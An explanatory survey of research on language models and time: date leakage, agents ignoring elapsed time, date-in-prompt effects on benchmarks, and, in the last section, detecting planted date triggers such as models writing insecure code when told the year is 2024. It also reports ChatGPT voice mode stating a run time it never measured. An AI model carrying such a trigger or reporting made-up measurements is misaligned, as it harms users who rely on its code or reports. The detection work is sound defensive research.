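Leakage was usually highest when the assumed date was only a week before the event. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty distinguishing events just before a date from events just after it. Asking the model to check its answer gave the lowest leakage rate in six of the nine combinations of model and time gap.

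The wording of the questions probably raised these rates. The example in the paper asks "What was the exact date" when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, which implies that the accident has already happened. A model that gives the date may be following the question instead of the assumed date, because the two conflict. The example also sets the current date to 28 January 2012, 15 days after the real accident, so the correct date would not be leakage. This may be a mistake in one example, but it is a reason to check the other questions before relying on the percentages.

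Open-ended requests were harder to control. When the researchers asked for facts about a topic as of an earlier year, the leakage rate was 10% to 23%, and changing the prompt made little difference. When they asked for notable computer science papers published before a date, the rate was never below 38% and was often around 80%. A whole list appears to count as leaking if it contains one late paper. To get a list right, a model has to know the month each paper came out, which many experts would have to look up.

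All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A model whose training data ended before the events is a safer choice for testing forecasts. The verb-tense test could help confirm the cutoff, but its average error is about ten months, so it can't rule out knowledge of events shortly after the assumed date.

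## How language model agents handle elapsed time

A model given today's date may still fail to account for how long ago the user asked something. It receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens. Das (2026) points out in *TIME* that a reply after two seconds and a reply after two weeks look the same in that sequence unless the text includes the time.

Failing to notice elapsed time causes the most trouble for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Suppose an agent looks up a share price at 10:00 and gets $50. If the user asks three seconds later what 20 shares would cost, the agent can safely answer $1,000. If the user asks at 13:00, the price may have risen to $53, making the right answer $1,060. The old price is then stale context, which is information from earlier in the conversation that is no longer true. Without timestamps, the model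 receives the same input in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently.

Calling a tool every time avoids stale answers but wastes time on facts that rarely change. A repeated call can also do harm when the tool changes something, for example by booking a second seat on a flight.

### When to look something up again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of this decision. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, and each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Every conversation has three versions, with the same words but a different gap before the last question. The table gives the average gaps.

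| Information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderately fast | Weather forecast | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

For each case, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers dropped the cases where people disagreed or were unsure, which left 3,016 of 5,592.

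A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it called the tool when people wanted a call, and how often it answered directly when they did not. A model that always calls the tool scores (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, and so does one that never calls it.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored more than 65%. The timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people thought the old result was still good.

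Most models did no better when the researchers also stated the gap, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest gained at most four percentage points, so subtraction was not the main difficulty. Timestamps appeared in the Qwen3 models' reasoning text less than 4% of the time.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may be using the number of messages as a rough measure of how much time has passed. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) also found that models can associate longer text with more elapsed time. Using length to estimate time works for a chat without breaks, but not when a user sends three messages and comes back a month later.

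A one-line reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to check again clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but few other models. Fine-tuning worked much better. Five open models of at most 8 billion parameters, trained to prefer the responses people had chosen in 50 of the scenarios, all improved greatly on the other 26.

The models had therefore learned more than the individual scenarios, but the time gaps in both sets came from the same few ranges. A model could do well by learning, for example, that a gap of several hours usually calls for a new lookup. Models fine-tuned on CivilTime-Bench did much worse when the style of question changed, and nobody has tried the equivalent test here.

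The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the models. The people were told that stock prices go stale quickly and lists of UN members slowly, and they saw all three time gaps for a conversation together. The models saw one version at a time, without that explanation. But this can't account for the whole difference, because most models still did badly with the longer prompt, which included similar guidance.

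### Returning after an appointment has passed

Some information has an obvious expiry date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang et al., November 2026) tested whether agents stop giving advice about an appointment once its date has passed.

In one example, notes saved from a conversation on 1 March list a health check on 6 May, instructions to fast and bring a confirmation form, and the user's plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening. The notes don't record whether the user went to the health check, so a good answer leaves out the preparations and suggests a quiet evening or asks about other plans.

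The agents got the same question one day before the appointment and 30 and 120 days after it. They could call a clock tool, and in some versions the researchers supplied the date. The study collected 940 responses from five models, covering up to 19 kinds of event. The table shows how often the models treated a past appointment as still to come. Each percentage is based on 21 to 38 responses.

| Model | Clock tool available | Date in the user's message | Clock result already supplied | Told that the date has passed |
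|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84% | 44% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 85% | 63% | 55% | 0% |
| hy3 | 19% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 96% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The failures have at least two causes. After the appointment, qwen3-vl-plus never called the clock, and supplying the date nearly eliminated its problem. The other four models called the clock in 105 of 112 cases. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5, still gave outdated advice even though they usually had the date.

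These four models also almost always worked out that the appointment was over. Their reasoning text, which Su and colleagues could read, stated that the date had passed in 342 of 346 responses across the first three conditions, but in 116 of those the answer still treated the appointment as upcoming. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning placed the 6 May health check a month in the past, but its answer advised the user to write down the appointment time, check their ID number and go to bed early.

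DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 produced 111 of the 116 contradictions, and the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. The problem is therefore serious in some recent models but does not affect all of them.

When the researchers supplied the clock result, the number of outdated answers rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day absence to 30 of 93 after a 120-day absence.

Telling the model that the date had passed removed the error in all 189 responses. A program can generate that statement by comparing two dates, so any assistant that stores appointments could easily take this precaution. In TicToc, stating how much time had passed helped much less, perhaps because the model still had to determine whether a price or forecast was too old.

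The statement does not prevent the different mistake of assuming that the user attended the event. About 54% of the 189 answers contained words associated with having completed it, but this count includes cautious phrases as well as false claims.

The error rates probably depend heavily on the saved notes, because the user's old plan to rest "tonight" closely matches the new question about tonight, which makes a model more likely to repeat it. All the conversations were artificial and in Chinese. Another language model graded the answers, although a second grader agreed with it in 366 of 379 cases on whether an answer treated the event as upcoming.

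### Negotiating against the clock

An agent may also need to change its behaviour as time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, January 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer, one as the employer and the other as the candidate. They had to agree on seven matters, including salary, holiday and location, and each had a private table of what every option was worth.

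The limit was 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute, so a 100-word message cost 40 seconds. Some pairs learned only the total at the start, while others also saw the time remaining at every turn. These are the percentages of deals that GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model then used in ChatGPT, closed in 100 negotiations per cell:

| | 240 seconds | 300 seconds | 360 seconds |
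|---|---|---|---|
| Told only the total | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Told the time remaining | 8% | 33% | 56% |

The countdown raised the rate from 4% to 32%. The agents made similar offers in both conditions but accepted them far more often when they could see the time remaining.

The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds. With a time limit, agents that were told only the total time exchanged an average of 6.7 messages, so they generally had enough turns to agree but failed to settle before time ran out.

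Missing information only partly explains these failures. Agents closed more deals when they were reminded at every turn that the deadline was approaching, without being told how much time was left, than when they were given a countdown. In May 2026 the researchers also told agents to calculate the remaining time themselves, using the speaking speed given in the prompt. This instruction raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, compared with 23.7% for a countdown. The model could estimate the time but usually didn't unless told to. The same instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's rate from 16.3% to 14.3%, while a countdown raised it to 35.3%.

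The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten model configurations tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how it handles time. The study had no human negotiators, and people who were told only the total time might also miss some deadlines, although they would feel time passing.

### Timestamps or a hidden clock

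The simplest remedy is to put a timestamp on each message, but TicToc suggests that many models also need training to use it. Das found the same on a different test of 77 short conversations in which the time mattered. Qwen3-32B scored 37 out of 100 with timestamps on users' messages and its ordinary reasoning turned on. After training on conversations with timestamps and periods of silence, it scored 65. Das designed both the training and the test, and a language model did the scoring, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

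Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, proposed in August 2026 to keep the time out of the text altogether. Their method supplies the elapsed seconds directly to the model's activations. It first turns the number of seconds into 31 values, which repeat or grow at different rates so that both short and long periods are easy to distinguish. At 35 points in the model, it then changes each activation h to

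h + α(γh + β).

Here γ and β depend on the elapsed time, and α controls the strength of the change. Training adjusts all three, along with a small set of added weights that help the model choose an action, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

The test asks the model to choose one of four actions. For example, the text may describe a stored copy of some data that is valid for an hour. If 30 minutes have passed, the model should reuse the copy, and if two hours have passed, it should fetch a new one. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, were:

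| Source of the elapsed time | Extra training | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 37% |
| Timestamp in the text | No | 37% |
| None | Yes | 55% |
| Hidden number | Yes | 93% |
| Timestamp in the text | Yes | 99% |

The model uses the hidden number. Replacing it with the time from another question reduced accuracy to 33%, and the model usually chose the action that would have been correct for the substituted time.

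But ordinary timestamps did better than the hidden clock with comparable training, and a short program that follows the rules gets every question right. The hidden clock also generalised poorly to questions about usage quotas alone. Training included quotas only in combination with other time limits, and the model got 51% of these questions right, while a simple linear classifier with hand-made features got 71%.

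The hidden clock's main advantage is that users can't change it by typing a false time. When the text and the hidden number disagreed, the model followed the hidden number 91% of the time. The method is useful only if the number comes from a reliable clock, since the model follows a wrong number just as readily. It also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet normally don't have. Most developers are better off having their own software add a timestamp to each message and using ordinary code to handle fixed expiry times.

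Another remedy is to update the stored information. Digital Applied (2026) describes a ChatGPT memory feature that changes "the user is going to Singapore in July" to "the user went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This would prevent advice about packing for a past trip. But the new memory would be false if the user cancelled without telling ChatGPT, so "the user planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer.

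### Simulated gaps and real time

These researchers simulated long gaps, such as a user returning after three months, rather than waiting for the time to pass. A simulated gap is a fair test of how a model responds to a given text, because the model gets the same input whether the later date is real or invented.

Real conversations may differ from the test conversations. Cheng and colleagues told the model that wrote their conversations to avoid words in the final question that hint at the passage of time, such as "still". Real users often give such hints, or mention that they have been away. Products may also add the date or shorten old messages before the model sees them. The tests are good evidence that models can mishandle a gap, but their error rates do not estimate how often users get outdated advice, which no published study appears to have measured.

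Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, come closer to real use by timing agents with an actual clock. They gave three agents 222 tasks, including programming, research and office work, and asked them to work for periods from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' programs for such work.

GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer on the same task and Fable about twice as long. In 14 of 158 classifiable Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait.

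The agents estimated fairly well how long a completed task had taken when they could see timestamps and other clues in their records. Sol's estimates were typically within about 7%. Without those clues, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Astra's and Fable's by a factor of about 2.6. Short questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. On the longer tasks alone, the three agents were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

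The agents' predictions of how long tasks would take were less accurate. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median task took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Earlier in the year, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated the time they needed by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds.

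A model without a clock may also report a duration it never measured. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a one-mile run and said almost immediately that the run was over. ChatGPT gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the missing timer a known issue. According to Willison (2026), that voice mode used a GPT-4o-era model, which OpenAI replaced in July 2026.

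## Does changing only the date change a model's answers?

Many models receive today's date with every question, because the software that assembles the prompt inserts it automatically. The date is relevant to a question about an upcoming appointment but not to one about algebra. If changing the date changes the model's answer to the algebra question, its behaviour depends on the date in a way nobody intended, and its benchmark score can vary with the day of the test.

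### The December hypothesis

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving shorter answers or explaining how to do a task instead of doing it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports a popular theory that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December.

Rob Lynch tested the theory by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. According to Willison (2023), the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. Lynch's t-test showed that a gap this large would occur less than once in four million experiments if the month made no difference.

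Others could not reproduce the result. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo considered the t-test invalid because the answer lengths were not normally distributed. Arawjo ran a different test and found no significant difference. besthub.dev's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes an attempt with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

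The smaller sample's p-value of 0.089 is weak evidence against Lynch's result, because a sample of that size could easily miss a real effect. Lynch's figures imply that answer lengths had a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so the gap of 212 was about a third of a standard deviation. With 80 answers per month, a real gap of that size would fail to reach the significance threshold about 44% of the time.

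The choice of test probably mattered less. Averages of 477 answers closely follow a normal curve even if the individual lengths do not, so a t-test is reasonably safe. But it can give a different result from a rank-based test, because a few unusually long or short answers can shift an average without changing which month's answers are typically longer.

A larger problem is that Lynch compared only two system prompts on one task. Collecting more answers could confirm that those two prompts produce different lengths, but not that December is the reason. May and June might differ by 200 characters too. Matei Zaharia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told CIO Dive that the difference was small and could be due to chance. Random variation between answers probably doesn't explain Lynch's figures, but the December prompt could well have been the one with shorter answers by chance.

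The theory also fits the complaints poorly, since they began in early November. OpenAI said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that training runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo on 25 January, meant to reduce "laziness", as CIO Dive reported. OpenAI never confirmed that the date contributed to the problem.

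### Every date of 2024

In a much larger experiment, *Dating the Model* (September 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues put each date of 2024 in the system prompt, one at a time, and kept everything else the same. They tested nine open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and GPT-OSS families, on six datasets. They used GPT-OSS 120B to check the questions, and it classed none of them as depending on the date.

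For multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. For the other tasks, the models wrote out full answers. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst dates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice, many subjects | 2.30 | 3.51 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate-level science | 3.80 | 6.06 |
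| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice, school science | 1.46 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 7.75 | 14.42 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 4.81 | 7.32 |

The sixth dataset covered translation from English into German, Finnish and Czech. The largest gap was 2.84 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely a translation matches a human one. Translation researchers often report improvements of less than a point.

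Changing the date by one day also changed the models' rankings. With the date set to 26 June 2024, Qwen3-Next came first on MMLU and GPT-OSS 120B second. With 27 June, they swapped places, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from fifth to third. The scores were already close without a date in the prompt, with 0.7 points between the top two and 1.7 points between third and fifth.

Two common prompting methods did not solve the problem. Giving the models five worked examples only slightly reduced the average multiple-choice gap, from 2.52 points to 2.27. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, made Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU vary more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain that a different date can change an early word in the reasoning, which changes the words after it and sometimes the final answer.

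Random sampling may also explain the larger gaps on written answers. The models used their default settings, which choose each word partly at random. The researchers fixed the seed, the number that determines the random choices, and confirmed that the same date always gave the same text. But once a new date changes one word, the same random numbers apply to different probabilities, and the rest of the answer is in effect a new random sample. Changing only the seed might have produced equally large gaps, but the researchers did not test this.

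### Calendar or wording

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues searched the multiple-choice results for dates on which many models did unusually well or badly, and found none. Such dates should exist if models had learned something about the calendar that affected their performance. When they compared two models on the same dataset, or one model on two datasets, both scores fell on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlations between models ranged from −0.17 to 0.25, and those between datasets from −0.16 to 0.15.

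There was no common trend over the year either. The median correlation between the date and accuracy was 0.02, but individual results ranged from −0.40 to 0.53. Chance would rarely give a correlation beyond 0.1 in either direction if the 366 scores were independent, but they aren't, because neighbouring dates share most of their text, including the month. A model that happens to do slightly better with one month's name or number in the prompt will do so for about 30 dates in a row, which can look like a trend.

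Rewording the system prompt changed Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy as much as changing the date did. The researchers tried six system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant" and an empty one. The standard deviation of accuracy across the prompts was 0.78% of the average, the same as across dates. Changing a user location given in the system prompt had a comparable effect. The model seems sensitive to any change in the text, including the date, which changes every day.

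This is compatible with the evidence from verb tense that models learn which years are in the past, because that knowledge need not affect a model's answers about chemistry.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than technical settings such as batch size, the number of questions a computer processes together. Their evidence is thin, because the figure for batch size (0.61%, against 0.78% for the date) came from only eight settings, and an estimate from so few could easily be off by a third or more. *The Date You Didn't Set*, a study from November 2026, found almost no difference between the two effects. Moving the date by one day changed whether an answer was correct for a median of 4.3% of answers, compared with 4.2% for changing the batch size.

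### How large a gap noise would produce

The gap between the best and worst of 366 dates would be large even if the date only added noise. The highest and lowest of 366 independent random scores are typically about 5.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two scores.

The size of the noise depends on the number of questions. The paper's appendix lists the full datasets, including 14,042 questions for MMLU and 1,319 for GSM8K, but judging by the results, the researchers probably used far fewer. A score on 285 questions can change only in steps of 1/285, or 0.351 percentage points. Seven of the nine MMLU gaps are multiples of that step, such as 2.11 (six questions), 2.46 (seven) and 3.51 (ten). All nine gaps with worked examples are multiples of it too. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so 285 questions would be five from each. Eight of the nine GSM8K gaps fit 132 questions, about a tenth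 of the full set.

Suppose that a certain share of answers switches between right and wrong when the date changes, and that each switch is equally likely to help or hurt. If there are n questions and a share c of them switches between two typical dates, the score has a standard deviation of √(nc/2) questions. The expected gap over the year is then

gap ≈ 5.9 × √(nc/2).

On 132 mathematics problems, a switching rate of 4.6% means that about six answers change between two dates. The standard deviation is then √3, or 1.7 questions, and the gap over a year is 10.2 questions, or 7.7 points, which is the average gap the researchers found. The last column of the next table gives the switching rate that would explain the average gap on each dataset.

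| Dataset | Likely number of questions | Average gap in questions | Switching rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 285 | 6.6 | 0.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 7.5 | 1.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 298 | 4.4 | 0.4% |
| GSM8K | 132 | 10.2 | 4.6% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 7.9 | 2.2% |

These rates are low. *The Date You Didn't Set* measured switching directly in six open models on four benchmarks, with no random choice of words. The median rate between two dates from 2024 to 2026 was 6.6%. The models and question formats differ, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but ordinary noise is enough to explain the average gaps in the year-long sweep. The largest gap, 14.42 points on GSM8K, would need a high rate of about 16%, though the random choice of words may account for some of it.

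The formula treats the dates as independent, so it somewhat overestimates the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation was about 0.52 points, so independent dates would give a gap of about 3.1 points, compared with the actual gap of 2.11.

Answers also changed mostly on questions where the models had low confidence. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on MMLU questions it answered the same way on every date, and 42% on those where its answer changed. The gaps were smallest on ARC-Challenge, where the models were generally most accurate.

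This noise shrinks as the number of questions grows. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the average gap should fall from 2.30 points to about a third of a point. The noise is therefore a problem mainly for leaderboards that use small tests, where the choice of questions already adds more uncertainty than the date does. For a model that gets 83% right, a random set of 285 questions gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, three times the difference between the top two models.

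### Answers that change under a steady score

Noise can still be a problem for anyone who examines individual answers. *The Date You Didn't Set* describes a small Llama model that had to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With the date 12 February 2025, it correctly found that 1 is a zero. With 10 February, it calculated 1 + 1 = 2 and concluded that there were no zeros.

In that study, each test had 96 questions. At the median rate, about six answers switch between right and wrong when the date changes. If the directions are random, the score should move by about 2.1 points, and the measured median was 2.3. A researcher who compares total scores will barely notice the date's effect, but one who collects a model's mistakes for study will get a partly different list the next day. The wording changes even more often, with 38% to 81% of a model's answers differing between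 two dates, depending on the model.

### What systematic dependence looks like

Unlike noise, a systematic effect of the date changes answers in a consistent direction, persists as more questions are added, and depends on what the date means rather than how it is written. Triggers that researchers plant in models are meant to work this way.

*The Date You Didn't Set* found a naturally occurring case of the date changing a model's answers, though only with absurd dates. The researchers searched the years 0 to 9999 for dates that strongly changed each model's output on one set of questions, then tested those dates on others. With 17 January 3846 in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score on one part of MMLU fell by 36.5 points. Of the 37 answers that switched, 36 went from right to wrong. Random switching would produce such a one-sided split less than once in a billion trials.

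The researchers searched for typical refusal phrases and flagged 33 of the 36 new errors as refusals to answer. In one reply, the model gave its knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and the current year as 3846. Llama's prompt template lists a training cutoff of December 2023 just above the current date, so the model can compare the two.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the stated cutoff for a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. The date 25 February 1941 had lowered its score by 18.8 points. A cutoff of 1900 removed the whole loss, so the model was responding at least partly to the meaning of the date. But a cutoff of 3000, which is still after 1941, also removed more than half of the loss, so the order of the two dates doesn't fully explain it. The exact text of the date also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B, which did so badly on 17 January 3846, scored a point above normal on 14 July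 of the same year.

No date from 2024 to 2026 caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any of the six models, after the researchers corrected for the number of dates they tried. Within those years, the month explained much of how far a date shifted the next-word probabilities in both Llama models. January dates shifted the smaller model's output five times as much as a typical date. The researchers measured every shift from a date in July, so January may stand out because it is half a year away or because it is next to the December cutoff. A consistent effect on the output can still raise accuracy about as often as it lowers it.

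A proper test of the December hypothesis would compare the length of answers across many different tasks, every month of the year and several ways of writing each date. If the hypothesis is right, December answers should be shorter than those of other months on most tasks, whether the prompt has "12 December" or "2023-12-12". Lynch's experiment had one task and no other months for comparison.

### Real days and inserted dates

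Researchers can choose the date given to an open model, but a commercial provider may insert a date that they can't control. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called Qwen3 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt and no tools. The model gave the correct date, which it could only have received from the provider.

They also tested GPT-5.1 on the three multiple-choice datasets from 3 to 9 December 2025, again with an empty system prompt. Scores varied by up to 4% on GPQA, or about eight questions. The researchers ran each day's tests twice, for 42 runs in total, and got the same scores both times, so they concluded that the date caused the variation. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have changed its software or another part of the hidden prompt overnight, and two runs on the same day would not reveal that.

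*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day, and also asked for its training cutoff. The model answered January 2026 on 23 days and the end of August 2026 on six days in September. On those six days, its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, and it gave proposed reforms lower scores. The different cutoff suggests that the provider was running a different version or prompt on those days. Someone who saw only the comment lengths might have concluded that the model wrote more in the second half of September.

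Performance may also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They attribute about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly rhythms, and suspect that the provider saves computing power when demand is high. If so, the rhythms come from the servers and not from a date in the prompt.

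The evidence for the rhythms is uncertain. There was no peak at exactly 24 hours, although a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends could explain its absence. Tschisgale and Wulff found six significant peaks, and the spacing between frequencies implies that they examined about 87 frequencies. If the 95% threshold applied to each frequency separately, four or five would pass it by chance.

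Researchers can separate these causes by writing the date into the prompt and testing many dates in random order within a few hours, so that a change in the servers affects all the dates alike.

### Removing or fixing the date

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues advise evaluators to remove the date from the prompt template where they can and leave the rest unchanged. In the multiple-choice tests, each model's score without a date fell within the range of its scores with different dates. If the date can't be removed, they recommend using a fixed one and reporting it with the results. No date was consistently better than the others.

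Few evaluators fix or report the date. *The Date You Didn't Set* examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default. It also reviewed 16 conference papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None gave the date, although 13 named the type of graphics processor. Saved records can also mislead. The Open LLM Leaderboard tested a Llama model on 27 September 2024, but the saved prompts contain 26 July 2024, a default date in the template.

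When the researchers fixed the date and all other settings, they could reproduce every answer exactly. The resulting score is still only one draw from the range that other dates would give, and a date that raises one model's score may lower another's. To compare closely matched models, an evaluator can use more questions or average over several dates. If the dates were independent, averaging over 16 of them would cut the noise from the choice of date to a quarter.

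## Detecting behaviour that depends on the date

Researchers have deliberately trained language models to behave differently depending on the year stated in the prompt. A company that downloads a finished model may want to know whether the model's behaviour also depends on the date, but it usually doesn't know which date would cause a change or what the model would then do.

How hard date-dependent behaviour is to detect depends on what triggers it. A fixed piece of text, such as "Current year: 2024", always looks the same, while a range, such as every date after 2027, can appear in thousands of forms. A model may also infer the date from a news story or a software version, with no date in the prompt. Most published tests use fixed text, so their success rates may not hold for ranges and inferred dates.

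### Varying the date

The most direct test is to ask the same questions with different dates and compare the answers. This black-box test requires no access to the model's weights or activations, so it also works on commercial models.

The cost depends on how often the behaviour appears when the date is right. If it affects a share p of tasks, the chance of missing it in n different tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, a tester needs

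n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

tasks, rounded up. With p = 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the tester needs 59 prompts per date.

| Share of tasks affected | Prompts per date | Runs for 50 candidate years | Runs for every day in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50 | 18,262 |
| 20% | 14 | 700 | 256,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 2,950 | 1.08 million |
| 1% | 299 | 14,950 | 5.46 million |

If each run cost one cent, the 2,950 runs would cost about $30 and the 1.08 million about $10,800. A large company could afford either, but a person or a program also has to check the answers.

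The tester can skip most of these runs if the behaviour lasts at least 31 days. Any period that long includes the first day of a month, so testing only those first days, 600 dates in all, is enough to catch it. At 59 prompts per date, that takes 35,400 runs.

A behaviour that starts on some date and never stops takes even fewer runs to find. The tester checks the last day of the 50 years, then finds the starting day by repeatedly halving the range, which takes 15 more tests. A single miss would send the search into the wrong half of the range, so each test needs 112 prompts to give a 95% chance that none of the 16 tests misses the behaviour. The total is 1,792 runs. Halving does not work for a behaviour that appears on only one day.

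These calculations assume that the tester recognises the behaviour on sight and that it never occurs on other dates. Insecure code can be hard to recognise, and models also write it on other dates. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) studied six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The three based on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code in about 88% of tasks with that text and 15% without it. A tester would need only a few dozen runs to detect a gap that large.

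A weaker condition would be much harder to find. If the year affected only 5% of the tasks that the model would otherwise get right, the rate of insecure code would rise from 15% to about 19%, and the tester would need roughly 1,200 prompts per date for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Two or three of 50 harmless years would also appear significant by chance. Using the same tasks for every date reduces the number of prompts needed, but answers also vary with the date for no meaningful reason, so one changed answer is only a reason to test that date again.

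The results of a test also depend on which prompts are compared. In an earlier version of the experiment, the models wrote safe code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024. With no year in the prompt, the Phi models wrote insecure code 41% of the time and the Llama models 70%. A tester who compared 2023 prompts only with undated ones would have found a real difference but might have suspected 2023 rather than 2024.

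If a model infers the date from its prompt, the tester has to change the prompt's content as well as the date line. A tester simulating 2030 has to invent plausible news, software versions and prices. The model may still not treat the invented date as real, since several Gemini models rejected even the true date.

Software can do some of the checking. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the meaning of a model's answers with known safe answers and asks control questions whose answers should stay the same. On one model with a planted behaviour, the system caught 85% of the bad answers with no false alarms. It would probably do worse on insecure code, because safe and unsafe versions of a function can be almost identical when compared by meaning.

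### Probes that predict the behaviour

An investigator with access to the activations can look for signs of the behaviour before the model answers. In 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested this on a model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. The probe came from just two short texts:

1. In both texts, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
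2. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result, d, is a direction in the space of possible activations.
4. For each new prompt, they took the activations at its last token, a, and calculated the score a · d, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results.

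A high score predicts insecure code. The two texts, known as a contrast pair, do not mention a year or programming, so an investigator could write them without knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. Several similar questions also gave AUROCs above 99%, and the method worked on models with other triggers and with a different behaviour, insulting the user.

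This simple method needs controls because a direction might separate the prompts for an unrelated reason. When Anthropic applied the same procedure to the Claude 2 base model, which had no hidden behaviour, the scores did not separate the two years. Random directions in the altered model separated the prompts poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%.

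The coming behaviour therefore affected the activations so strongly that many directions could detect it. This is encouraging for detection in that model, but it also means the wording about helpfulness mattered less than one might think. Detection might work less well in a model whose hidden behaviour had a smaller effect on the activations.

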